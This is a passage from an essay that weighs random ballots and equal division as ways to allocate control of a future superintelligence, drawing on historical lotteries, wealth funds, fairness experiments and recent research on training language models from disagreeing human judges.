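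Early sales of vouchers explain only part of the inequality that followed. Many of the largest fortunes came from a separate programme in 1995, when the Russian government pledged stakes in major oil and metals companies to banks as security for loans. It didn't repay the loans, and the banks or their associates acquired the stakes at very low prices. As with the tribal land, much of the wealth was never distributed to ordinary people as shares, so banning the sale of vouchers wouldn't have prevented this.

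In 1976 Alaska's voters took a different approach to oil revenue by creating the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend, in recent decades usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Residents don't own any part of the fund, so nobody can persuade them to sell their share.

Alaska's dividend is exposed to politics. Legislators first planned to pay more to people who had lived in the state longer, but the US Supreme Court struck down that formula in 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money set aside for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022. Alaskans could vote him out, and he later lost office. But a dividend from the only superintelligence would be much less secure if whoever controlled it no longer needed anybody's votes.

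### Lotteries for land and for military service

Georgia gave away most of its land by lottery. After land companies bribed its legislators in the 1790s, the state turned against private deals and held eight draws between 1805 and 1833. In 1832 it raffled land that belonged to the Cherokee, whom the US government expelled in 1838. Nearly every adult white man in Georgia took part. The draw gave the Cherokee nothing and was fair only among the ticket holders, who had no right to the land.

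Because chance selected the winners, economists can compare them with the losers much as they would in an experiment. Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie found that by 1850 the winners of the 1832 draw were richer on average, by about the median man's wealth, but the poorest winners were about as poor as the poorest losers. In *Shocking Behavior* (2016), Bleakley and Ferrie found that winners had slightly more children but didn't send them to school more. Winners' sons had no more wealth, income or literacy as adults than losers' sons, and their grandchildren were no more likely to be literate or at school.

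In Georgia the advantage from winning had largely disappeared within a generation, which is a warning for any scheme that divides resources once and relies on families to pass them on. The comparison is limited because a farm takes skill and labour to run, whereas a superintelligence could manage an estate for its owner. The Georgia prize was also modest. A family could lose that much wealth through one bad investment, but would find it much harder to waste 240 billion stars.

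In December 1969 the US government held a lottery to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for the Vietnam War. Officials put the 366 possible birthdays into capsules and drew them on live television. They had loaded the capsules into a box month by month and mixed them poorly, so dates late in the year tended to come out early. With perfect mixing, each month's average draft number would have been close to 183.5, but January's was 201 and December's was 122. The military eventually called men with numbers up to 195. That included 26 of the 31 December birthdays, compared with about 17 expected from an even draw.

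Nobody appears to have cheated. Millions of people watched, but they could see only the capsules coming out, and statisticians found the pattern only afterwards. The mistake would be much worse in a single draw for control of a superintelligence, because nobody could work out the odds from one result or hold a fairer draw the next year. In a safer method, many rival parties would each commit to a secret number and then reveal it, and the sum would determine the winning ballot. If even one party chose its number at random, none of the others could predict or steer the result, as long as nobody could back out before revealing their number.

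Both of these lotteries selected people. No government is known to have settled an important public policy with a random ballot, so there is no real record of whether the losers would comply. The nearest examples use chance only at the end of another procedure. In January 2018, Virginia election officials drew a name from a bowl to settle a tied race, which also decided which party controlled the state's House of Delegates. The Coptic Orthodox Church chooses its pope by having a blindfolded child draw one of three names selected by a vote. Unlike a pure random ballot, which could pick any fanatic's choice, these procedures remove unpopular candidates before the draw.

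### What people accept in experiments

Experiments can show how people react to unequal results, though only for small stakes. In *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences*, Herreiner and Puppe (2009) recruited 192 people in Bonn, almost all of them students, to bargain in pairs over four indivisible goods. The goods were worth different amounts to each person, in an experimental currency converted at 24 units to the euro. Each pair had ten minutes to exchange offers and messages by computer, and both people got nothing if they failed to agree.

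In one problem, each pair could divide the goods so that both people received 45 units, or so that one received 46 and the other 75, which was better for both. Of the 43 pairs that reached an agreement, 22 chose the equal split and 19 chose the 46/75 split. Choosing the equal split cost one person about 4 cents and the other €1.25. The remaining two pairs chose a division worth 66 to one person and 40 to the other.

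The researchers also ran versions in which people saw how each of them ranked the possible bundles, but no amounts of money. In a similar problem, only 2 of 24 pairs chose the division with the most equal ranks, while 17 chose another that was better for both people. Herreiner and Puppe suspect that people tolerated a gap in ranks because it might not mean a gap in money. So if a market showed Ann how much more Ben had gained from trading galaxies, she might reject trades that would help her too. Hiding the figures could make agreement easier, but she might reasonably want to know them.

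Even pairs that rejected the equal split often used it as a starting point and moved to a division that was better for both. This somewhat supports Drexler's view that equal division is a focal point. But what counts as "equal" is much more obvious to two students who can see each other's payments than to people choosing between the living, the dead and future generations.

According to Herreiner and Puppe's summary, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) found that people accept unequal distributions more readily when they result from a procedure that was fair beforehand, such as an unbiased draw. This supports the case for a random ballot, although accepting a few euros less than a stranger is very different from accepting that a stranger will decide everything.

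People seem to resist leaving decisions to chance when the stakes are high. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) presented people with dilemmas in which no argument favoured either option. Participants often agreed the options were equally good and still opposed tossing a coin. They objected most in matters of life and death, even when they thought the people involved should have the same chance of being saved. They disliked using an actual coin more than the abstract idea of choosing at random, but were more open to a coin toss as a safeguard against favouritism.

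Keren and Teigen suggest that a coin toss conflicts with the idea that decision makers should have reasons and take responsibility. That objection would probably be very strong for a decision about the whole future. Organisers might do better to present a random ballot as protection against a ruling group than as a way to choose the best plan. But Keren and Teigen's evidence came from reactions to imagined cases, and people who faced permanent rule by a majority they feared might feel differently about a draw.

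### Training language models from conflicting judgements

Since 2025, researchers have applied several of these rules to the smaller question of how a language model should answer when the people judging its answers disagree. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name its favourite colour. They invented a population in which two in five people preferred red to green to blue and three in five preferred blue to red to green, and generated 2,048 comparisons from it. Standard training made the model answer "red" almost every time, because red did best across all the comparisons. A method that approximates a maximal lottery, which is a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average, made it answer "blue", the majority's favourite. When preferences formed a circle, this method gave each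 colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled on one arbitrarily.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count "blue" as a success because they want models to follow the majority. Under a random ballot, the model would have answered "red" 40 per cent of the time. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) warns that maximal lotteries can favour models that serve some groups of users very badly. Halpern and colleagues add that adding near-copies of an existing answer can change the lottery, however close the copies are. This matters for language models because they can phrase the same answer in many ways.

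In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to give each group's favourite answer in proportion to the group's size, as a random ballot would. They showed that developers can't do this exactly from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose half the people rank gardens first, archives second and wilderness third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair then ties. Every pair also ties if half rank archives first, gardens second and wilderness third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Yet gardens are the favourite of half the first population and of nobody in the second.

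Their method therefore estimates, for each option, the largest number of people who could have it as their favourite. If only three people in ten prefer archives to some rival, at most three in ten can put archives first. The method gives each option a chance of being chosen in proportion to this limit. The table applies it to the earlier split of six, three and one, with the park as everyone's second choice.

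| Option | People who put it first | Lowest support against any rival | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardens | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| Archives | 3 | 3 | 21% |
| Wilderness | 1 | 1 | 7% |
| Park | 0 | 4 | 29% |

The estimate is wrong about the park, but the mistake helps. If everyone rates the park at 0.8, the expected value is 0.66 for a garden supporter, 0.44 for an archive supporter and 0.30 for the wilderness supporter, compared with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under a random ballot. The method isn't strategy-proof, but it limits what a group can gain by lying. A group with 30 per cent of the population can never raise its favourite's chance above 65 per cent.

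Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training produced recommendations that people preferred to a random alternative 78 per cent of the time, but it gave some groups' favourites no chance of being recommended. With the proportional method, people preferred the recommendation only 60 per cent of the time, but every group's favourite got at least 49 per cent of its proportional chance. The results were weaker when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small language model, on the favourite colours of a thousand invented people, and at least one colour got only 9 per cent of its proportional chance. In a larger test on 52,000 prompts, another AI model supplied the judgements. Kim and colleagues call these results initial evidence.

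Other researchers have studied people who misreport their judgements during training. Suppose one answer is worth 0.5 each to Ann and Ben, and another is worth 0.75 to Ann and nothing to Ben. A developer who maximises the total picks the first. If Ann pretends to hate a feature of the first answer that Ben likes, that answer appears worthless to her and the developer picks the second. Ann gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that one such person can ruin the result almost completely in the worst case. They also prove that with 100 people, a strategy-proof method, under which nobody gains by misreporting, may achieve as little as a hundredth of the best possible total.

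Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates how much each person values each feature of an answer and uses the median, which one person can't shift far by exaggerating. People then have little to gain from lying, and with enough people and data the result approaches the best total. This holds only if the model can adjust the features independently of one another. They support the method with proofs and report no experiments in the main paper.

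A developer can also achieve the average effect of a random ballot without drawing anyone's name. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that one model can answer with just enough randomness to give each person the same average benefit as they would get if a randomly chosen person decided each question, though in some cases it can only come arbitrarily close. They also find that standard training already has the same average effect as following a randomly chosen judge on each question, provided the model answers in line with its fitted scores. The result that standard training follows the Borda rule applies to a different stage, in which developers push the model towards the highest-scoring answer.

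Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their methods to real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. When 2,387 people judged model answers, the random ballot, standard training and maximising total benefit each left some of them worse off than a coin toss between answers would have. The researchers could guarantee everyone a minimum benefit, but the average fell as they raised that minimum. On these data, the random ballot lost only a limited part of the best possible total. In theory it can lose nearly all of it, when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. The results also assume that a fixed list of features, 15 for the model answers, captures what people want.

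These studies are poor evidence about how to divide a future. A language model gives millions of answers, so randomness in them evens out, and a user who dislikes one can ask again or switch models. Developers can retrain a model that turns out badly. None of this would be true of one permanent instruction to a superintelligence. Model answers also don't use up anything that other people need, and none of the experiments gave participants a reason to fear one another. Many of the judgements came from invented populations or from another AI. Even with real participants, researchers must state whose preferences define success, according to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), and a few thousand annotators can't stand in for humanity.

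The proofs apply to a superintelligence better than the experiments do. No superintelligence, however capable, could work out each person's favourite future from a record of which of two futures the majority preferred. The organisers of a random ballot would still have to ask people what they wanted most, or learn it some other way.
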